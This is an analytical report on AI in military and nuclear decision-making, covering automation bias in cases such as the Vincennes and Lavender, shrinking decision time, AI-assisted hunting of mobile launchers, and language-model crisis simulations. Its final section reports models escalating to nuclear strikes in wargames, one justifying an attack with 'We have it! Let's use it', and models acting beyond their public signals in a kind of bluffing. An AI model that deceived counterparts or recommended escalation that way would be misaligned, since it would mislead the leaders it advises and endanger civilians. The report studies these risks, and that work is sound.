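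### The Vincennes in 1988

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the American warship Vincennes is often cited as the opposite case. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the Aegis data were accurate and showed the airliner climbing past 12,000 feet at about 380 knots. Several crew members remembered it at about 7,800 feet, and some reported that it was descending. The captain was also fighting Iranian gunboats and had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The inquiry concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

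The inquiry's records show that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgement to people. A crew member called the plane an F-14 fighter after his equipment picked up a military identification code, which may have come from another aircraft near the airport. The records contradict two other accounts. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified the plane as civilian, while an article from the Stanley Center says that Aegis misidentified it as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much.

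It is also unclear whether the crew distrusted the machine at all. Ding reports that the display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings. An engineer on the project had argued in the 1970s for adding an indicator that showed this. The system may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen data for a different aircraft. Misreading explains at least as well as algorithm aversion why the correct data in the ship's computers did not prevent the attack.

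### An experiment in nine countries

In an experiment, researchers can control what people see and whether the advice is right. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft that had some of its features hidden.

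In most test rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been through "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. They estimated that people with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. The researchers think this is because people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little are overconfident, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

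The result is weaker evidence of automation bias than it may seem, because it counts switches that corrected a mistake along with those that gave up a right answer. The estimate for the highest index scores is also uncertain, since few participants scored near the top. Another analysis supports the researchers' explanation more directly. Among people who had done badly during practice, accuracy in using the advice rose with AI background, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

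### West Point cadets and civilians

Soldiers might respond differently from the general public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis separates right advice from wrong and covers only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

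| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| AI-advised trials analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Modelled chance of following advice that was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the trials analysed, including those where the error was impossible (nobody can follow wrong advice when the advice is right). Since the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, about half the trials probably had wrong advice. On that assumption, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 trials, or 8 per cent, and civilians in 143 of about 796, or 18 per cent. These rates are close to the modelled rates, which are based only on trials with wrong advice.

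The same arithmetic makes the figures for rejecting correct advice doubtful. If the advice was right in half the trials, both groups "rejected" correct advice about 90 per cent of the time. That rate is implausible unless it includes people who had already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch. It probably does, because the researchers defined following advice as switching to it. The 45 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often people dismiss good advice, and it does not establish that algorithm aversion is more common than automation bias.

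The difference between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice is more convincing, although it rests on only 20 errors by cadets. Skill at the task may explain part of it. Civilians got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options, while cadets got 77 per cent. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. However, the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

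The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. In their model, a person's AI background had no significant effect on whether they followed wrong advice. The model assumed that any effect went in one direction, so it would have missed a rise followed by a fall like the one in the first experiment.

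Other limits make it hard to apply the results to a crisis. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Cadets are not experienced officers, and identifying an aircraft from its wings and tail is much simpler than judging an enemy's intentions. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answers. So it cannot show how often staff would overlook an outdated record because their software had not flagged it.

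Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Judging an adviser by its testing is sensible if the testing was relevant, which is hard to ensure for missile-warning software.

### How many errors get past a reviewer

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 (1 per cent) are wrong, and a person reviews every recommendation before anyone acts on it. The modelled rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are the relevant ones here because they apply when the advice is wrong.

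| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations approved, out of 10 | Share of approved recommendations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1% |
| Civilians who can check the evidence | 1.8 | About 0.2% |
| Cadets who can check the evidence | 0.8 | About 0.1% |
| Someone with no independent information, who rejects one in five at random | 8 | 1% |

The shares for civilians and cadets assume that they approve nearly all the correct recommendations. On these figures, human review removes most of the errors, and cadets let through fewer than half as many as civilians. This benefit depends on the reviewer being able to tell whether the advice is right. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because one of the aircraft's three distinguishing features was completely hidden in them, so participants could not check the advice.

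In the last row, the reviewer sees only the recommendations and cannot tell the wrong ones from the right ones. Rejecting one in five stops 2 of the 10 errors but also throws out 198 of the 990 correct recommendations, so 1 per cent of the approved recommendations are still wrong. A more suspicious reviewer would reject more of both kinds without changing that rate. To do better, the reviewer needs information that the recommendation does not contain, such as the original image, data from a different sensor or a call to someone at the site.

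Adding reviewers helps only if they work independently. If a second cadet checked the same evidence without knowing the first one's answer, and their mistakes were unrelated, the expected number of errors would fall from 0.8 to about 0.07, but it would stay at 0.8 if the second cadet just trusted the first. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the report that the airliner was descending. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the inquiry, wrote that it was not clear whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

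### Why greater accuracy can weaken vigilance

The calculation also makes the doubtful assumption that people stay as alert when 1 per cent of the advice is wrong as they were when about half of it was. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a reviewer finds, on average, at most one error per 100 checks. At one in 10,000, the reviewer may work for months without finding any, and checking starts to seem pointless.

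This also happens to experts and senior managers. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the case of Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016. He wrote that he became so comfortable he drove past motorway exits while absorbed in emails or calls. A few weeks later, a driver who was watching a film died when Autopilot failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky.

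Better accuracy still usually reduces the total number of errors. If the system in the example made 1 wrong recommendation per 1,000 instead of 10, cadets would have to miss 83 per cent of the wrong ones, rather than 8.3 per cent, to let through as many as before. However, the remaining errors may come from unusual situations that the designers did not foresee, where a person's judgement matters most, and by then the person may be out of practice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War helped lead its crews to trust it without question in 2003. Operators could come to trust nuclear warning software in the same way after it had reported no attack every day for years.

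### The dispute over Lavender

The most prominent claim of automation bias in a recent war concerns Israel's Lavender system, which helped identify suspected members of Hamas. According to Keating, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Ford (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that Lavender reportedly helped compile a list of 37,000 people. A 10 per cent error rate would mean 3,700 errors, although it is not clear that the rate applied to the whole list.

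Kahn and colleagues dispute part of this account. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, they write that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They argue that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

Both explanations could be true, but the first makes the officers responsible and the second their commanders. If officers approved targets without looking at the evidence, they relied too much on the machine. If commanders had decided that a 90 per cent chance of being right was enough, a careful officer could follow every rule and still approve one wrong target in ten. Training officers to be more sceptical would help in the first case but do little in the second, where commanders would have to change the rule.

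Ford, a former senior State Department official, says the reports often conflict and he cannot judge their merits from outside. Lavender is therefore a plausible but unproven example of rubber-stamping. Records of how long officers spent on each target, what evidence they saw and how many targets they rejected would provide much of the evidence needed to settle the question.

Ford mentions similar concerns about Project Maven. One media account described operators agreeing with the system's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Another report said that an operator could approve up to 80 targets an hour with the software (one every 45 seconds), compared with 30 without it (one every two minutes).

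### Orders, quotas and the chain of command

An organisation can cause over-reliance even if no one in it has a psychological bias towards machines. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, the senior officers who wrote the procedures are responsible for the result. Army guidance from 2002 gave the Patriot crews instructions of this kind by making automatic engagement the default mode, and critics said that training relied on rote drills instead of judgement.

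Quotas can have the same effect. Suppose an officer must clear 80 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes five minutes. The officer can check at most 12 of them, or 15 per cent. If 10 in every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, about 8.5 of those 10 would go through unchecked. If the officer is as good as the cadets at checking the others, about 8.6 would be approved in total. Knowing exactly how unreliable the system is would not help an officer who wasn't allowed to slow down. In Gaza, according to one account that Ford quotes, operators felt "enormous pressure to accelerate and increase the production of targets".

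Orders can also make people quicker to believe a warning, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. After an Iraqi jet attacked the American warship Stark in 1987, the navy revised its rules for commanders in the Persian Gulf to stress that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The captain of the Vincennes therefore had a duty to protect his ship from an aircraft he could not identify. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs defended the captain's reliance on his crew, arguing that nobody can double-check every piece of data during a battle.

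A president would depend on subordinates in much the same way, and a trusted general's endorsement may make an AI system's conclusion more persuasive. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, a human analyst with extensive testing and training led people to change their answers more often than any other adviser did.

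## Shorter decision time and fear of a disarming strike

Checking a machine's advice takes time, and a president who wants to launch under attack has only minutes. AI could lengthen or shorten the time available to decide. It could also help one side find the other's hidden nuclear weapons, which would give the other side a reason to use them early. The pressure to decide quickly and the pressure to use weapons early can both arise even when the software makes no errors.

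### Who gets the time that AI saves

Suppose a missile will land in 30 minutes. Officers need 8 minutes to assess the warning, 5 to bring the president and advisers into a conference, and 7 to send the orders and launch. These illustrative figures leave the president 10 minutes to decide. If AI halves the assessment time, the president has 14.

Commanders could instead use the time saved to launch earlier, for instance so that more missiles leave their silos before the first warheads arrive. If new plans require the launch order 6 minutes sooner, the president has only 8 minutes to decide, less than before the upgrade.

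| Minutes of a 30-minute flight | Assessment | Conference | Sending orders | Earlier deadline | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| AI halves the assessment | 4 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| Plans then require an earlier order | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Against a submarine's missile with a 15-minute flight, the faster assessment would not help enough, because the three steps would still take 16 minutes.

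Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets out the hopeful case that faster detection could "buy back time" for a leader to think carefully instead of reacting on instinct. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, argues similarly in the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI*. He thinks AI might also combine intelligence reports a few minutes faster than people can, and that those minutes would matter.

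Software probably could not save as much as four minutes unless officers checked less or acted on satellite data alone, because detection is already quick. According to Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's annual report on China, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes. Officers who want a second source then have to wait until the missile comes into a radar's view, and software cannot make that happen sooner.

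China may be moving towards a posture, described in the Pentagon's report, in which it would fire back after a warning but before the incoming warheads explode. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* judges that Beijing probably prefers technical remedies for false alarms to political safeguards that could slow its reaction. It adds that Chinese optimism about AI's ability to recognise false alarms undermines the practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor. If these outside assessments are right, China would use the time that AI saves to launch faster.

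The deadline depends on launch policy. SIPRI considers time pressure most dangerous for states that can launch within minutes of a warning, such as Russia and the United States, and less dangerous for France, which has no such policy. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) urges governments to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Without such plans, the ten-minute limit would not apply, regardless of the warning system's software.

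### How one side's speed puts pressure on the other

American commanders want to fight conventional wars faster than an opponent can respond. In March 2026, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said that AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds and helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). He added that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

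American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war and had passed 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Cooper called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The total was more than 5,500 by 11 March, and Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports a final count of more than 13,000 after six weeks.

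These totals imply nearly 600 targets a day between 5 and 11 March and fewer than 300 a day after that. The pace was much higher on the first day than in any later period, because commanders could use target lists from before the war. Software was therefore probably not the main limit on the pace. Commanders may have been running out of worthwhile targets, since President Trump reportedly said on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target".

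Even so, a campaign at this pace can move faster than diplomacy. At 600 targets a day, a government that took two days to consider a ceasefire offer would lose another 1,200 targets before it replied. Political review can also fall behind. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes software that reads damage reports after an attack and produces new target lists within minutes. Officers may approve every strike on those lists while the leaders who authorised the campaign are still reviewing the first round. Possibly no one has asked how the enemy will interpret the strikes as a whole.

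Competition can then push both sides to act faster. Suppose one state buys software that lets it strike hundreds of targets in a day. Its rival calculates that it could lose its command posts before its leaders have met, so it removes a step from its launch procedures. The first state sees that the rival can now fire sooner and looks for a way to strike even earlier. This can happen even if neither state wants a war and the software works less well than the rival fears.

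Horowitz describes how this could affect nuclear forces. A government might worry about losing a conventional war before it had time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, or pre-delegation, which means authorising lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances.

But Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that states would behave this way. Leaders want to keep control over escalation, armed forces distrust systems they cannot fully test, and nuclear war plans already allow for sudden defeat in a conventional war. These are good reasons to doubt that states would hand a launch decision to a machine, but weaker reasons to doubt that they would shorten deadlines, since a government can drop a review meeting without automating anything. Horowitz says there is too little evidence to settle the matter, but he expects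 a state's choices to depend mainly on how confident it is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack.

### Finding and destroying hidden missiles

A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before they can be used. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains why a successful one is nearly impossible today. The attacker does not know where all the mobile launchers and submarines are, and its missiles are not fast and precise enough to destroy every silo before the missiles inside can launch. The article forecasts that AI could change this by the mid-2030s.

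A disarming strike becomes harder as the number of targets grows. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, it should expect five to survive, and its chance of destroying all 50 is about 0.5 per cent. Raising the rate to 99 per cent per launcher increases that chance to about 61 per cent. Against only ten launchers, the chance of destroying them all is about 35 per cent at the lower rate and 90 per cent at the higher one. This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', although one good type of decoy could save many of them at once. The results are consistent with SIPRI's judgement that large and varied arsenals will probably remain fairly secure, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

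To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker needs sensors that cover the area where it might be. The sensors must scan the area again before the launcher has moved far, and the time between scans is called the revisit time. A person or software must then distinguish the launcher from a lorry or a dummy, and a weapon must arrive before the launcher moves away. Horowitz stresses this last step, because knowing where a launcher was at one moment is not enough to hit it half an hour later. In a disarming strike, the attacker would have to do all this for every launcher at about the same time.

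Trained classifiers mainly speed up identification. The table illustrates how much that helps against a launcher that can drive 40 kilometres an hour in any direction.

| Method | Longest gap since the last look | Analysis | Weapon's travel time | Area where the launcher could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, human analysts, distant missile | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | About 11,300 square km |
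| Satellite, AI analysis, distant missile | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 30 minutes | About 5,200 square km |
| Drone watching continuously, AI analysis, weapon nearby | None | 1 minute | 3 minutes | About 22 square km |

Faster analysis cuts the area by about half, but the remaining area is still larger than many cities. The much greater reduction in the last row comes from the drone and the nearby weapon, which would have to survive over enemy territory. A real launcher mostly keeps to roads, so the true areas would be smaller, though the comparison would be similar.

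Vaddi suggests that the United States might one day use such weapons against mobile launchers. A conventional weapon already circling in the region could hit a launcher quickly, so planners would no longer need to reserve a nuclear weapon for it. He argues that this would let the United States manage with fewer nuclear weapons. The launcher's owner would have reason to see this as a threat to its deterrent, and to think that an opponent might be more willing to strike because it could do so without using nuclear weapons.

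Submarines are harder to find, and experts disagree about how long that will last. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, told ChinaTalk that the United States cannot count on hiding such large vessels over the next five to ten years. He argues that AI is good at separating a faint signal from noise, so a searcher will need much less signal. Vaddi, in the same interview, does not think submarines will become easy to find soon, but he says even a 10 per cent rise in the risk to them might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

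Horowitz's doubts are about the equipment. Underwater drones have limited power and little room for sensors, and they cannot easily send data through seawater. Even watching the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take a very large number of sensors, along with better batteries and smaller electronics. McGuire may be right that AI can analyse faint signals, but sensors would still have to record and transmit them first.

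The owners of these weapons can also protect them by moving launchers more often, hiding them under covers or in tunnels, and building dummies. An attacker who cannot tell 50 real launchers from 150 dummies has to hit all 200. Camouflage still lowers the accuracy of trained detectors. Horowitz thinks a government would hesitate to try such an attack because it could fail in many ways. He makes an exception for an attack without warning, when the defender might not yet be hiding anything.

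### When belief is enough

A government cannot test whether its rival can find its missiles, so it has to guess from the rival's satellite launches, military budgets and boasts. If it underestimates the rival's ability, it could lose its deterrent. Horowitz notes that perception influences how states behave more than reality does. SIPRI says fears about advanced American conventional weapons are probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up, although nobody has shown that the United States could find all of China's missiles.

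A government that fears a disarming strike can respond in three main ways during a crisis, and each carries a risk:

- It can disperse its launchers. pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a commentator's newsletter, states that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at their bases in peacetime. Moving them out makes them safer, but to a rival watching by satellite it may look like preparation for an attack.
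- It can delegate authority, so that killing the leaders does not prevent retaliation. More people could then order a launch, and some of them would have only local and possibly mistaken information.
- It can fire early, or plan to fire on less evidence. Any false alarm then becomes more dangerous.

Overconfidence can affect the attacker as well. Horowitz warns that armed forces tend to overrate a new technology soon after they adopt it, and that a state with too much faith in AI surveillance might take more chances in a crisis. Its rival might share this exaggerated belief, and then a capability that did not exist would make one side bolder and the other more frightened.

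Vaddi suggests that in calmer times governments might try to agree not to threaten each other's submarines, but he expects the United States to resist such a limit. American strategy favours rivals' forces being secure in peacetime, because those rivals then feel less pressure to fire first, but in a nuclear war the United States would want to find and destroy those forces.

### Chinese firms' claims to have tracked American forces

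During the 2026 Iran war, Chinese companies advertised that they could use AI to track American forces. MizarVision, a firm in Hangzhou, published images showing the movements of two aircraft carrier groups and the number of aircraft of each type at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how the company uses AI to analyse satellite images, flight signals and ship broadcasts. MizarVision also claims it can track the transport of American medium-range missiles in Asia "in real time".

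Another Hangzhou firm, Jing'an Technology, said it had locked onto more than 100 American warships and recorded over 100,000 military movements in the weeks before the war. It released what it described as a recording of communications between two B-2 stealth bombers, and later deleted it. The B-2 can carry nuclear weapons, so this claim comes closest to involving nuclear forces.

American officials and former intelligence analysts doubt that Chinese firms can penetrate the communications of stealth aircraft. Some analysts point out that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president surprised Beijing, although MizarVision says it had tracked the build-up "months in advance". A person familiar with MizarVision's platform told the Post that the firm has no real-time access to American satellite images. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks such companies may be a way for Chinese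 intelligence to respond to pressure over its failures.

The official American accusations are narrower than the companies' advertising. In May 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision and two other Chinese entities. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses MizarVision of publishing open-source images of American military activity. More seriously, it says that The Earth Eye provided satellite images to Iran and that Chang Guang collected images of American and allied bases in response to Iranian requests. The fact sheet does not mention AI. Chang Guang develops AI to read its own satellite images, as its paper *CGEarthEye* (2025) describes, but this does not show that anyone used the software to track American forces.

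Counting parked aircraft at a known base is much easier than finding a launcher in a forest. An aircraft carrier moves, but it is huge and has no cover at sea. The published images are therefore good evidence that a private company can monitor large, visible forces, but weak evidence that anyone can track hidden nuclear weapons. The claim about medium-range missiles would be more relevant if there were public evidence for it.

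The American reaction, however, shows that a government may act before it knows how good a rival's tracking is. Officials and experts disagreed about whether the firms posed a real threat, but Washington still imposed sanctions. In April it asked American satellite companies to withhold images of the Middle East, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*. In late November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported that the government had made such a request because Iran might use the images to target troops. Hegseth, asked about adversaries who share intelligence with Iran, said "we move things around". Moving aircraft is a sensible precaution, but a rival might be alarmed if a government moved its nuclear missiles for the same reason.

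### Conventional strikes on nuclear sensors and bases

A fast conventional campaign also raises the risk of inadvertent escalation, because it leaves less time to notice which targets also serve nuclear forces. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 targets supports the enemy's nuclear forces, and the attacker does not know which. A campaign that hit 1,000 targets on its first day, as the American one in Iran did, would on average hit one of these that day. At 50 targets a day, hitting one would take about 20 days on average, which would give the two governments longer to warn each other. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but a campaign at the same pace against China or Russia would carry this risk.

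Several recent attacks have hit such assets. In 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and in June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases and said it had hit 41 aircraft of the strategic air force. SIPRI reports that Ukraine used AI-enabled drones in several attacks on bomber bases and warning radar. Russia's revised 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Kimball writes that India struck infrastructure related to nuclear weapons in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Su and colleagues make a weaker claim about the missile that hit a nearby air base.

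Iran did something similar on the first day of the 2026 war, when it damaged a large American-made early-warning radar in Qatar. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* reports that the attack hit at least one of the radar's three faces. Ground photographs published in April were consistent with that damage, but The Aviationist (2026) could not tell from them whether the radar still worked. The radar mainly detects missiles in the region, and there is no public evidence that the damage weakened warning of an attack on the United States. But it belongs to the same family as the radars in Greenland and Britain that do provide such warning.

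TWZ points out that losing such a radar would leave fewer ways to check whether a warning is false. It would also shorten the time available for a decision. Suppose, in the illustrative budget, that the lost radar would have confirmed the attack after 8 minutes and the next one could confirm it only after 14. The president would then have 4 minutes left instead of 10, or would have to decide on the satellite's evidence alone. Better software could not replace the missing radar data.

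None of these attacks led to nuclear use, which is some evidence that governments can tolerate them. But Ukraine and Iran have no nuclear weapons, so when Russia and the United States lost radars, they had no reason to fear that the attacker would follow with a nuclear strike. China could not rule out a nuclear strike if American missiles destroyed one of its warning radars during a war over Taiwan. The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is a closer comparison because both countries have nuclear weapons, but it lasted only days.

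Targeting software could help by marking sites that also serve nuclear forces, much as Maven now helps analysts recognise civilian buildings. It could mark only those whose nuclear role someone had discovered and recorded, and governments keep many of these roles secret, partly to protect the sites from attack.

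## What language models choose in simulated crises

Armed forces already use language models to help plan operations, and staff could ask one how to respond to an enemy's move. A model that tends to recommend force could make a crisis worse even when every fact in its answer is correct and leaders have enough time to decide. Since 2024, researchers have tested for this tendency by describing crises to models and recording which actions they pick. The models' choices depend heavily on the rules of each test.

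### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of one model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models and ran each one ten times in each of three starting situations.

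All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. The fifth model was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. It once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack, and such attacks made up about 7 per cent of its actions.

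*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with people. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, choosing from 21 actions up to an invasion. Language models then simulated similar teams. The difference between how often the models and the experts chose an action was not statistically significant for 16 of the 21 actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o.

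GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing listed three presidential priorities: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. This was perhaps because the first two priorities outweighed the third. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results, so these models were a poor guide to how a particular kind of leader would behave.

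*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) used nearly the same crisis but let five models advise the president in their own words. The researchers asked each model the same question 20 times and measured how much its answers differed in meaning. All five gave inconsistent advice, and some pairs of answers had almost nothing in common.

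Part of this variation in advice comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. The researchers therefore set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all the randomness, and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most models, rewording changed the advice more than randomness had.

### A tournament between model leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer and more detailed simulation with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

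On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced a signal, a public statement of what it would do, and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could react to the other's choice until the next turn.

The models had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a score between -95 and 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions. When a side picked a nuclear option, even an alert, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident. In an accident, the program replaced the choice with an option one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

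The simulation separated what each model signalled from what it did, which made bluffing visible. Claude's actions matched its signals in 84 per cent of its low-level choices, but at higher levels it went further than it had signalled 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time.

The table shows how far each model escalated. Each model appeared 14 times, 12 times against the other two models and twice as both sides of one game against itself.

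| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 14 (100%) | 14 (100%) | 13 (93%) |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 12 (86%) | 11 (79%) | 9 (64%) |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or above | 9 (64%) | 4 (29%) | 5 (36%) |
| Full nuclear war | 0 | 1 (7%) | 2 (14%) |

Tactical use here means a limited nuclear strike on a military target, and a strategic attack is one on major cities.

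### What the 95 per cent figure counts

Payne uses the tournament's best-known figure, 95 per cent, for two different things. In one passage, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which can be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. In another, it is the share of games in which tactical nuclear weapons were used.

Both statements can be true, since 95 per cent of 21 games rounds to 20. GPT-5.2 did not reach nuclear signalling in one of its appearances, so both sides reached it in the other 20 games. GPT-5.2's game against itself never went beyond signalling, so at most 20 games could have included tactical nuclear use.

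The second figure includes every game in which either side reached that level at least once. It also counts two higher options that are worded as threats, one to destroy major cities and one described as a final warning. Payne reports that on three occasions a side made such a threat when neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon, so the counts of nuclear use may be slightly too high.

These choices were much less common as a share of all decisions. The paper lists 28 at or above tactical nuclear use that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made one on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 decisions, or about 11 per cent. That is still very high compared with the real world, where no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

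### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The deadline made the most difference to GPT-5.2. Without one, it reached tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With one, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. Payne suggests that training had given the model a strong preference for restraint, which no longer held when the alternative was certain defeat.

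However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without. In one, the enemy was plotting to overthrow the government, and the prompt included the words "all options must be considered". The clearest evidence for an effect of the deadline itself comes from a contest over mineral deposits, in which nobody's survival was at stake. Whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win all the mining rights. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that the alternative to a limited nuclear strike was "certain strategic defeat", launched the strike and won. Isolating the deadline's effect would require running the same scenario with and without a deadline.

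Questions put to a model in a real crisis would often mention a deadline, especially if missiles were on their way. If a deadline makes a model's advice more aggressive, a test without one would miss the problem.

Full nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a scenario in which intelligence agencies reported that the enemy was about to launch. According to the prompt, the side that struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning and several tactical nuclear strikes, respectively, and the program's accident rule raised each choice to full nuclear war. The tactical strikes would have meant nuclear war even without the accident, though a more limited one.

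Claude responded differently to the scenario about an imminent enemy launch. It noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Outside the game, a model could receive a false report of an imminent launch. If it accepted the report without question, it might recommend a first strike, and its reasoning would look sound to anyone who also believed the report.

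Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling the other side that a move had been unintended, but none did. Their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. In a real crisis, staff who ask a model to explain an enemy's sudden move would want it to mention that the move might be a mistake.

### Why no model made a concession

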